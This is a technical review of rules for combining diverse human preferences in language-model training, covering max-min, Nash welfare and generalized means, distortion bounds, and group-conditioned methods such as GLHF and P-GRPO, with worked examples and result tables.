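With exact optimization, a max-min policy's minimum is at least as high as that of the policy that maximizes the average, but its average may be lower. The difference in averages depends on how much the groups or objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez found almost no conflict between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer, so prioritizing either one there would sacrifice little of the other. Training with only 10% of the weight on helpfulness raised the helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702 and the correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706.

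In the clearest measurement of this trade-off, the image and text classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues gained a large amount of worst-group accuracy and lost less than 3 points of average accuracy. Most people would accept that trade-off, but no question in those tasks had different right answers for different groups.

Language-model results are less consistent. The next table averages the win rates for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in the Qwen 2.5-7B test of MPO, where Reward Soups is the equal-weight baseline.

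| β | Method | Mean win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 51.2 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 55.0 | 53.1 |

At β = 0.1, MPO's mean score was 2.4 points lower than that of Reward Soups, and its minimum was 1.5 points higher. At β = 0.5, MPO scored higher on both. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower than Reward Soups on both measures at both settings, perhaps because its reward models were weak. In the survey experiment by Srewa and colleagues, aggregating with the hard minimum likewise produced a lower average score and a lower worst score than aggregating with the plain average.

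These comparisons don't isolate the loss in performance caused by the aggregation rule. That would require training policies on the same reward models with the same algorithm and varying only how the rewards are combined.

### Redrawing the groups

A group's average can be high even when a subgroup is badly served, so dividing a population more finely can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A finer division can also change the policy greatly. In the three-response example, A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and C is worth 0.6 to both. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always answers C.

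Now suppose the developer discovers a third group, to which A is worth 0, B is worth 0.2 and C is worth 0.1. Whatever the size of this group, the max-min policy then answers B 71% of the time and C 29%. The third group's expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.17, while group 1's falls from 0.60 to 0.17. Group 2's rises from 0.60 to 0.89 because its favourite response also suits the third group.

Adding groups also makes it more likely that one will seem badly off only because of estimation error. If ten groups are equally well off and the errors in their estimated scores are normal and independent, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations too low on average. With 100 groups, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low. Finding the group that is really worst off also takes extra comparisons, and group-robust preference optimization can put more weight on noisy groups even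 when training can't help them.

Averages depend on group boundaries too if each group gets equal weight. Splitting a group into two identical halves doubles its weight relative to each other group but doesn't change the minimum, so max-min can't be gamed this way. Max-min still depends on the boundaries in other ways, but a developer can limit this problem by choosing the groups before seeing the results and requiring enough comparisons from each one to estimate its score.

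### Overstating dissatisfaction

Annotators who know the rule can also influence the policy by misreporting their preferences. In the three-response example, suppose group 2 under-reports its reward for C as 0.45. Without a KL penalty, the policy then answers C 87% of the time and B 13%. Group 2's true expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65, while group 1's falls to 0.52.

This lie requires only a small change in behaviour. With A's reward fixed at 0 and B's at 1, an honest group 2 would choose C over A 65% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. To make C look worth 0.45, it would have to choose C over A 61% of the time and B over C 63%. The group would gain just as much if it were 1% of the population. Under an average with 80/20 weights, however, the policy would still always answer A even if group 2 claimed that C is worth 1.

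Misreporting can leave both groups worse off. If both pretend that C is worth 0.45, an even lottery between A and B looks better than C, and each group gets 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would get if both were honest. Each group still has an incentive to exaggerate, because it gains if the other stays honest.

Other rules share this weakness. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their view. Zhong and colleagues cite *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) as showing that methods for combining diverse preferences, including their own, need not be strategyproof, so an annotator may gain by lying. That paper also analyses a trade-off between truthful reports and high collective welfare.

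A single annotator usually has little power under max-min with known groups, because each group's reward averages over its members. Coordinated annotators are the larger risk. When a developer infers the groups from people's choices, a few annotators who make the same unusual choices might even get their own group, which the policy would then have to serve.

Park, Liu and colleagues propose attaching a cost to each report to encourage annotators to be honest. Each annotator assigns probabilities to the candidate answers instead of picking one. Their utility is a measure of how close the combined opinion is to their own, minus the cost. With suitable costs, reporting truthfully is the best strategy whatever the others report, as in a well-designed sealed-bid auction.

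The guarantee assumes that annotators trade off influence against cost in this way, and a developer would have to impose real costs on them. It also requires the developer to maximize a sum of utilities. In the standard auction mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else, so each person does best when the total is highest. These payments don't generally make honest reporting optimal when the developer maximizes the minimum utility.

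### Rawls, Harsanyi and Sen

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considered an objection much like the 1% example, that large gains or losses for the better-off might depend on tiny changes for the worst-off. He replied that his difference principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, because in a just society with a competitive economy, improving the prospects of the better-off would tend to help the worst-off too. The closest parallel in language-model training is a response that suits everyone, such as a short, positive film review, but a developer can't assume that such a response exists for every prompt.

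Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Harsanyi argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize average utility. In the example, that means choosing A, which offers a 99% chance of 1. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he objected that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

Rawls thought that guarding against the worst outcome made sense under three special conditions: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. The first condition seldom holds in language-model training, since a developer can usually estimate how many users belong to each group. The other two are plausible for advice about a medical emergency but not for the tone of a film review, which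 counts against applying one worst-case rule to every prompt.

Harsanyi's argument for averaging concerns utilities that already reflect how people feel about risk. Bradley–Terry rewards reflect how consistently people choose, so the argument doesn't justify averaging learned rewards either. Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons also isn't guaranteed to maximize average welfare. A utilitarian who thinks an extra unit of reward matters more to someone with little of it could apply a concave function, such as a logarithm, before averaging. Several of the intermediate rules below do this.

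One egalitarian argument starts from a modest principle, Peter Hammond's 1976 equity axiom. Under this axiom, if two people disagree about two options and one of them is worse off under both, the worse-off person's preference should prevail. Hammond, Sen and others showed in the 1970s that the axiom, with some standard conditions, leads to leximin.

However, applying the axiom repeatedly has extreme results. Suppose 99 people start at 1 and one person starts at 0. Each step lowers one of the 99 from 1 to 0.1 and raises the worst-off person by 0.001. Every step is acceptable under the axiom, because it affects only two people and the worse-off one gains. After 99 steps, 99 people have 0.1 and the last has 0.099. Anyone who rejects this outcome has to give up the axiom or one of the other conditions, even though each looks reasonable in a conflict between two people.

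Conitzer and others argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse feedback. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) cites work that uses axioms such as monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance to derive a family of rules ranging from the average to the minimum. The axioms can narrow the choice, but a developer still has to pick a rule from that family.

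### Formulas for the rules in between

The simplest compromise is a weighted mixture of the average and the minimum:

(1 − χ) Σ η(u) R_u + χ min over u of R_u

Here η(u) is group u's share of the population, and χ runs from 0 (the average) to 1 (the minimum). In the three-response example, the policy switches from A to C when χ passes 0.25. In the 1% example, it switches from A to B only when χ passes 0.90. Any χ between 0.25 and 0.90 protects the 20% minority without letting the 1% minority impose the large loss.

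Ramesh and colleagues propose the same mixture for training losses. They acknowledge that their worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. In the appendix, they replace it with

(1 − χ) Σ μ_u L_u + χ max over u of L_u

where the developer chooses the fixed weights μ_u, which can be equal. The formula guarantees each group a weight of at least (1 − χ)μ_u. A noisy group can take the rest of the weight, but the others keep learning. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

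Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages over the worst-off fraction q of people. With groups, it equals

min over λ of Σ λ_u R_u, where λ_u ≤ η(u)/q

and the weights λ_u are non-negative and sum to one, as before. The cap stops a small group from taking all the weight. When q is 1, the rule gives the average, and when q is no larger than the smallest group's share, it gives the minimum. In the three-response example, the policy answers C for any q below 0.5. In the 1% example, it answers B only if q is below about 0.011. Oren and colleagues' method for text applied the same idea to topics.

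Generalized means give low rewards extra weight without a sharp cutoff:

(Σ η(u) R_u^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Setting p = 1 gives the average, and the rule approaches the minimum as p goes to −∞. As p approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare, the product of the rewards with each raised to the power η(u). Each training step weights group u in proportion to η(u) · R_u^(p−1). Under Nash welfare, members of a group with half the reward of another group therefore count twice as much as that group's members.

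Nash welfare often divides probability in proportion to group size. If A and B were the only responses in the three-response example, it would choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. The table shows what each rule chooses in both examples without a KL penalty. Every rule except the minimum uses population shares.

| Rule | Three-response example | Rewards of groups 1 and 2 | 1% example | Average reward in the 1% example |
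|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 1.00, 0.00 | A | 0.99 |
| Mixture, χ = 0.5 | C | 0.60, 0.60 | A | 0.99 |
| Worst-off 10% | C | 0.60, 0.60 | A | 0.99 |
| Nash welfare | A 50%, C 50% | 0.80, 0.30 | A 99%, B 1% | 0.98 |
| Generalized mean, p = −1 | A 28%, C 72% | 0.71, 0.43 | A 74%, B 26% | 0.76 |
| Minimum | C | 0.60, 0.60 | B | 0.10 |

Weighting by group instead of by person changes the results. If each group has equal weight, maximizing Nash welfare always selects C in the three-response example. In the 1% example, it selects B 56% of the time, and the average reward falls to 0.50. A developer who adopts an intermediate rule still has to decide whether to weight groups by size.

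These rules don't remove the need for a common reward scale either. Multiplying all of one group's rewards by two doesn't change which policy Nash welfare selects, but adding a constant to them can. Measuring rewards as gains over the reference model cancels the constant. However, if one group is indifferent between all policies, its gain is always zero, so the product is zero for every policy and can't be used to rank them.

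The DARC score from the previous section is another intermediate rule, and it can handle negative rewards, unlike most generalized means. In the 1% example, it switches to B only at about κ = 46, far above the 1.9 needed for C in the three-response example.

### Guarantees for learned rewards

Researchers had applied rules of this kind to language models before max-min training was introduced. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bakker and others that fine-tuned models to find consensus among people with diverse preferences, using isoelastic welfare functions. With equal weights, these functions rank outcomes the same way generalized means do, and one parameter controls how much priority the worse-off receive.

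Zhong and colleagues analyse the average, Nash welfare and the minimum when the developer must learn the rewards from a fixed dataset. They assume known group labels, honest annotators, and linear Bradley–Terry rewards that share a small set of underlying features. To allow for estimation error, they choose the policy whose welfare is highest under pessimistic estimates of the rewards. They bound how far this policy falls short of the best one if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

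The bounds show that a developer can approach the best policy for any of the three rules, but they don't determine which rule to use. In Zhong and colleagues' two-party example, the coin flip and the compromise tie under both the minimum and Nash welfare.

They also analyse preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For these, they look for a von Neumann winner, a policy with at least a 50% chance of being preferred to any other. This avoids comparing rewards between groups, but it gives the worst-off no priority. If annotators in the three-response example follow the Bradley–Terry model and each person counts equally, the winner always answers A.

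Park, Liu and colleagues estimate a reward model for each person instead of each group, using features learned from everyone's data. They combine the models with a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, and prove how much data is enough for a policy trained on the combined reward. They also show that, under a standard model of choice, combining people's probability distributions over answers can give the same result as combining their rewards.

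### Training by projection

A generalized mean is harder to train on than a weighted sum, because its best policy is not a simple product of the policies trained for each reward. Xiong and Singh get around this by turning the problem into a series of weighted sums. The developer chooses p, the weight of each objective and a target c, which defines a set of acceptable reward combinations: those whose generalized mean is at least c. In the theoretical version, each round has three steps:

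1. Estimate the current policy's expected reward on every objective, minus the KL penalty, and average the result with those of earlier rounds.
2. Find the nearest acceptable combination, and use the direction towards it as the new weights.
3. Find the best policy for the weighted sum with those weights.

If the current rewards are (0.9, 0.2) and the target is a minimum of 0.5, the nearest acceptable point is (0.9, 0.5), so all the weight goes to the second objective. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

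The proofs assume linear rewards with known features and enough variety in the comparisons. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and another as 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons per objective. To fix the arbitrary constants, Xiong and Singh require every objective to have the same average reward under a known baseline policy, which in effect compares objectives by their gains over that policy.

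Maximizing the minimum also requires a target c close to the best achievable value c*. With m objectives, the resulting minimum is within (√m + 1)|c − c*| of c*. With three objectives, an error of 0.1 in the target could leave the minimum up to about 0.27 below c*.

Xiong and Singh tested a simplified version on Llama 2 7B, running seven rounds and estimating the expected rewards from 100 training examples. It combined separately trained policies, so changing the weights required no retraining. The table compares it with MaxMin-RLHF when both were set to maximize the minimum. The means are calculated from the published scores.

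| Objectives | Method | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | Projection | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.197 | 1.097 |
| Harmlessness, humour | MaxMin-RLHF | 1.530, 1.146 | 1.338 | 1.146 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Projection | 0.034, 0.497 | 0.266 | 0.034 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | MaxMin-RLHF | −0.135, 0.393 | 0.129 | −0.135 |

The paper describes its method as performing better, but each method won on one pair. On both pairs, the method with the higher minimum also had the higher mean, so the differences reflect how well each method optimized rather than a trade-off between fairness and average performance.

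They also tested an intermediate rule, with p = 0.5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, their projection method ended 0.02 to 0.23 from the acceptable set, depending on the objectives' weights, while fixed-weight combinations of the same policies ended 0.08 to 1.14 away. For harmlessness and humour, the distances were almost equal at three of the five settings. This measure favours the projection method because it minimizes the distance to the acceptable set, which the fixed-weight combinations don't take into account.

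Training directly on the generalized mean of each response's rewards did worst in both tests. Negative rewards have no real square root, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero. They suggest this left the policy without a training signal wherever a reward was negative. Adding a constant to the rewards would avoid the problem but would change which policy scores highest under the rule.

Their framework can also represent groups that agree on how helpful or harmless a response is but differ in how much each quality matters. Each group then has its own acceptable set, and training can target the overlap or minimize an average of the distances to the sets. In a test with two invented groups, the method that targeted the overlap ended closer than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF at seven of ten settings. Reward models supplied every score, so the test doesn't show whether real users would prefer the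 result. Xiong and Singh suggest learning p from people's preferences in future work, which would let users influence how much priority the worst-off receive.

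## Policies that answer each group differently

Max-min rules, and compromises between average and minimum utility, matter most when everyone gets the same policy. Much of the conflict disappears if the policy takes the user's group as input. Suppose there are two responses and two groups of equal size, and each group values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Under a shared policy, raising one group's utility lowers the other's by the same amount, so average utility is always 0.5. A group-conditioned policy can give each group the response it prefers, so both get a utility of 1.

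Conditioning on group membership helps only to the extent that membership predicts preferences. If 30% of each group's members preferred the other group's favourite, giving each group its own majority's favourite would give 70% of people the answer they prefer. The developer also has to learn each group's preferences from comparisons, which record what people chose but not how much they cared.

### How much utility comparisons can miss

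Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because this information is missing. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, as little as half the utility they could have had. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and the best achievable policy is subject to the same KL limit as the learned one.

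In their model, each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities u:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(θ(u(y) − u(y′)))

The number θ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter used above for the strength of the KL penalty.)

Suppose θ is 5 and there are many possible responses. About 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When people compare A with another response, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group 38%, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, so every response wins half the time, although A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can find A except by luck. Several comparisons per person could reveal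 the two groups, but standard methods ignore who made which choice.

Using populations like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(θ/2) · (1 + e^(−θ)) / (1 − e^(−θ))

when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. The table gives this limit for several values of θ, along with their upper bound for ordinary RLHF without a KL limit.

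| θ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about how strong a preference is. People waver more when two responses are close in value. If θ is very high, they almost always pick the response they value more, whether the difference is large or small.

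### Nash learning and ordinary RLHF

Nash learning from human feedback (2024) searches for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats in more than half of comparisons. This policy is the von Neumann winner from the previous section with a KL limit added. Gölz and colleagues prove that the policy's distortion never exceeds the lowest guarantee in the table, whichever reference model and pairs of responses the developer uses.

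The proof is short. Let L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(θ) − 1/2)/θ. For any two utilities between 0 and 1, the sigmoid satisfies

σ(θ(u(y) − u(y′))) − 1/2 ≤ θ(L · u(y) − ℓ · u(y′))

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses shows that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. Distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

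RLHF can do much worse once a KL limit applies. In the paper's example, most people love response C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the reward model scores A and B mainly by how often each beats C. The minority's preferences are just enough to put B ahead of A. The reference model almost never generates C, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so the main choice left is between A and B, and RLHF favors B. At θ = 10, A's average utility can be hundreds of times B's.

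That example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs without the mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to θB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log-ratio between the two distributions of responses. When these distributions match, distortion is of order θ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

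*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle, and its lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is good news for developers who sample both responses from the reference model, because they avoid the mismatch. Developers introduce a mismatch when they reuse comparisons of other models' responses or prompt a model for deliberately varied responses, which Zhang and colleagues found necessary for learning some preferences at all.

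None of these results protects a particular group. In the three-response example with an 80/20 split, Nash learning without a KL limit always answers A. Its average utility of 0.8 is the highest possible, so its distortion for the whole population is 1. Group 2's utility is 0, although it could have been 1.

### One response distribution per group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group in a list. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), assumes that the developer chooses the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to.

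If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each one. But a user who is over 45, a woman and a parent can belong to three groups but gets only one response distribution. The groups' demands don't conflict, because if every combination of memberships had its own Nash policy, no fixed distribution could beat the result on average in any group. The difficulty is getting enough data, since five overlapping groups can produce 32 combinations, many with few people.

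GLHF instead keeps one response distribution and one weight for each group. For each new user, it goes through four steps:

1. Mix the distributions of the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
2. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user which is better.
3. Give the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one.
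4. Move each of the user's groups towards the winner, and raise the weights of the groups whose distributions scored better than the mixture.

Suppose a user belongs to two groups that currently have equal influence. The first group's distribution gives A 80% and B 10%, and the second's gives A 40% and B 30%, so the mixture gives A 60% and B 20%. If the user prefers A to B, A scores 0.25, which is B's share of their combined probability, and B scores −0.75, which is minus A's share. The mixture's average score is zero. The first group's distribution scores 0.125 and gains weight, while the second's scores −0.125 and loses weight. Both distributions then shift towards A.

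The method also keeps each distribution within the KL limit. Its final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds, so a new user's group memberships are enough to determine their response distribution.

### A guarantee for every group at once

For each group, Brodkey and colleagues bound how far any fixed distribution can beat the learned policy, measured as the distribution's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The bound holds for all groups at once and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. Adding more groups raises it only slightly.

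If people follow the Bradley–Terry model above, every group's distortion approaches the same L/ℓ that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. Groups whose members agree get a stronger guarantee. Suppose θ is 4 and a group's best fixed distribution gives its members an average utility of 0.8, while giving each member their favourite would raise the average to 0.9. With unlimited data, the general guarantee is 0.39 and the stronger one is 0.69. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the stronger guarantee equals the best achievable utility.

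Group-robust preference optimization gives a weaker guarantee than GLHF, because the largest loss can come from a noisy group while other groups remain far from their optimum. GLHF compares each group's result with what that group could achieve, so noise in one group doesn't allow poor results for another. An indifferent group also does no harm, because it prefers no distribution to any other.

The same bound still protects noisy groups less. Suppose one group prefers its favourite of two responses in 95% of choices, and another group does so in 60%. If no distribution may beat the policy by more than 0.1, the policy must give the first group its favourite at least 89% of the time, but the second group only 50% of the time.

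Overlap between groups can also hide people who are badly served. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because type 2 counts in both groups. Adding a group that contains everyone gives the population its own guarantee, but types 1 and 3 would need their own groups to guarantee them better treatment.

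The formal bounds are informative only with far more data than the experiments had. At 95% confidence, with the coffee study's four options, six groups and KL limit, the bound for people aged 45 and over is about 2.5, which is uninformative because no margin can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 comparisons from that group, all for a single prompt.

### Four coffees and six explanations

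Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted four coffees and scored each from 1 to 5. They used data from 375 people to choose the groups and data from the other 3,369 for training and testing. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who mostly work from home.

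The researchers simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, and the higher-rated coffee won. They then used the held-out ratings as utilities and compared each group's average utility with the average under that group's best fixed distribution.

The second study used six fixed answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer while playing one of 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents, using 167 to choose the groups and the other 1,497 for training and testing. The table gives the distortion of the worst group, averaged over repeated training runs.

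| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with only the group of everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning and the version of GLHF without subgroups both did worse for the worst-off group than serving the four coffees at random. They raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several subgroups. Loosening the KL limit improved Nash learning's results further for the whole population but worsened them for older people, women and people with less coffee expertise.

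The population average barely showed this. Distortion for everyone together was 1.005 under Nash learning and 0.992 under GLHF, a gap of about 1%, while worst-group distortion differed by 0.20. (A value below 1 is possible because GLHF can give different people different coffees.)

The uniform policy did much worse in the second study, partly because it gave a third of its probability to the wrong answers. Population-wide training can therefore help the worst-off group when some options are bad for nearly everyone.

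GLHF's lead also held when the simulated choices were noisy. At θ = 4, its worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the explanations, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. But with much noisier coffee choices, at θ = 1 or below, GLHF with random pairs did slightly worse than the uniform policy.

These results are clearer evidence for using group memberships than for GLHF itself. None of the competing methods had access to them, so the studies don't show whether GLHF beats simpler methods that do. The researchers also chose several groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data beforehand. Using ratings as utilities assumes that one step on the scale means the same to everyone, and the ratios depend on treating the lowest rating as zero.

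Neither study trained a language model. The policies assigned probabilities to four coffees or six finished answers, and each study had only one prompt. A language model can give an enormous number of responses to any prompt, and the guarantee requires more data as that number grows. A developer would need a way to apply what the method learns from some prompts and responses to others, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

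### Adjusting rewards by group during training

Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization (P-GRPO) trains language models with rewards standardized against each user group's past rewards. Standard group relative policy optimization instead standardizes rewards across several responses sampled for the same prompt, and the "group" in its name refers to those responses.

Wang and colleagues argue that the standard calculation favours majority preferences, but it compares only rewards for responses to the same user, because the prompt already contains the user's profile. In their numerical example, three groups' responses earn the reward 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, and they calculate that the first two groups supply weaker training signals. P-GRPO's formula gives exactly the same signals if every prompt in a group has that group's success rate, so the example doesn't show that P-GRPO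 corrects the imbalance. The formula differs from the standard calculation only when rewards vary from prompt to prompt within a group.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B predicting which film a MovieLens user watched next. Users were sorted into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. Stratified GRPO standardizes rewards by cluster within each training batch, and VPL learns a code for each user's preferences.

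| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO had the highest accuracy, but it narrowed the gap between clusters by only about one point. With a single running record for everyone, accuracy was 73.0% and the gap was 10.1 points, so some of the improvement didn't come from the clusters. All these accuracies are well above the 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for the standard algorithm that the same paper reports elsewhere on what appears to be the same task.

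P-GRPO's accuracy depended on the clusters. It fell to 74.3% when the researchers replaced half of the cluster labels with random ones, and to 72.0%, almost the same as the standard algorithm's, when all the labels were random. More clusters helped up to a point, but the gap grew from 6.9 points with 20 clusters to 26.9 with 50, perhaps because the smallest clusters had too little data.

Two language models judged the written text and preferred P-GRPO's output to the standard algorithm's in 50 to 56% of comparisons for music descriptions and 67 to 75% for book reviews. The groups for the book reviews were star ratings, which the prompt stated, so that result is more about writing a review with a given sentiment than about serving different people. With P-GRPO, scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 points.

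### When the group is unknown or everyone needs one answer

A group-conditioned policy needs the user's group as an input every time it answers. Brodkey and colleagues point to account-based services that already store custom instructions and memories of past conversations. New or anonymous users have no such record, so the developer needs a shared policy for them and must again consider how well it serves the worst-off group.

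Guessing a user's group wrong can be worse for them than giving them a compromise response. In the three-response example, a user whom the developer puts in the wrong group gets a response worth 0, while C would have given them 0.6. Guessing beats C for a group only if the guess is right for more than 60% of that group's users. Each group has to be checked separately, because a classifier that put everyone in group 1 would be right for 80% of all users but give everyone in group 2 a response worth 0.

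Asking people which group they belong to would be simpler, and in this example they would have no reason to lie, because they get their favourite response by telling the truth. But they may not want to reveal their age, health or politics to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting central storage of preference data, for instance with federated learning, which trains on data that stay on users' devices, or differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records.

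Even a correct group label can lead to stereotyping. Clustering by age, gender and occupation gives people the answers that others in their group preferred, so someone whose tastes are unusual for their group may get worse answers than a shared policy would give. Nationality would be an especially risky label because values differed so much within each country in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out of personalization. Learning from a person's own choices would avoid using a label, but it needs more data from that person.

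Some outputs also have to be the same for everyone, such as an encyclopedia article, a public notice or an organization's official reply. In other cases, different answers are possible but undesirable. Wang and colleagues give factual information and safety-critical applications as examples, and warn that personalization could deepen political divisions or help people target misinformation. GLHF has no safeguard against this, because it scores responses only by people's preferences. If a group preferred one of the wrong explanations of why the sky is blue, GLHF would train the model to give that explanation to the group.

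If everyone must get the same policy, the developer again has to choose how to divide losses. Brodkey and colleagues mention two other approaches, both from 2026. Kim and others look for a shared policy that represents groups with different favourites in proportion to their size. Latham and Moharrami maximize the population's welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, a minimum of 0.3 for group 2 would make the policy choose A and C with equal probability, with an average utility of 0.70. The developer would still have to decide how high to set the minimum, and whether 0.3 on one group's scale means the same as 0.3 on another's.
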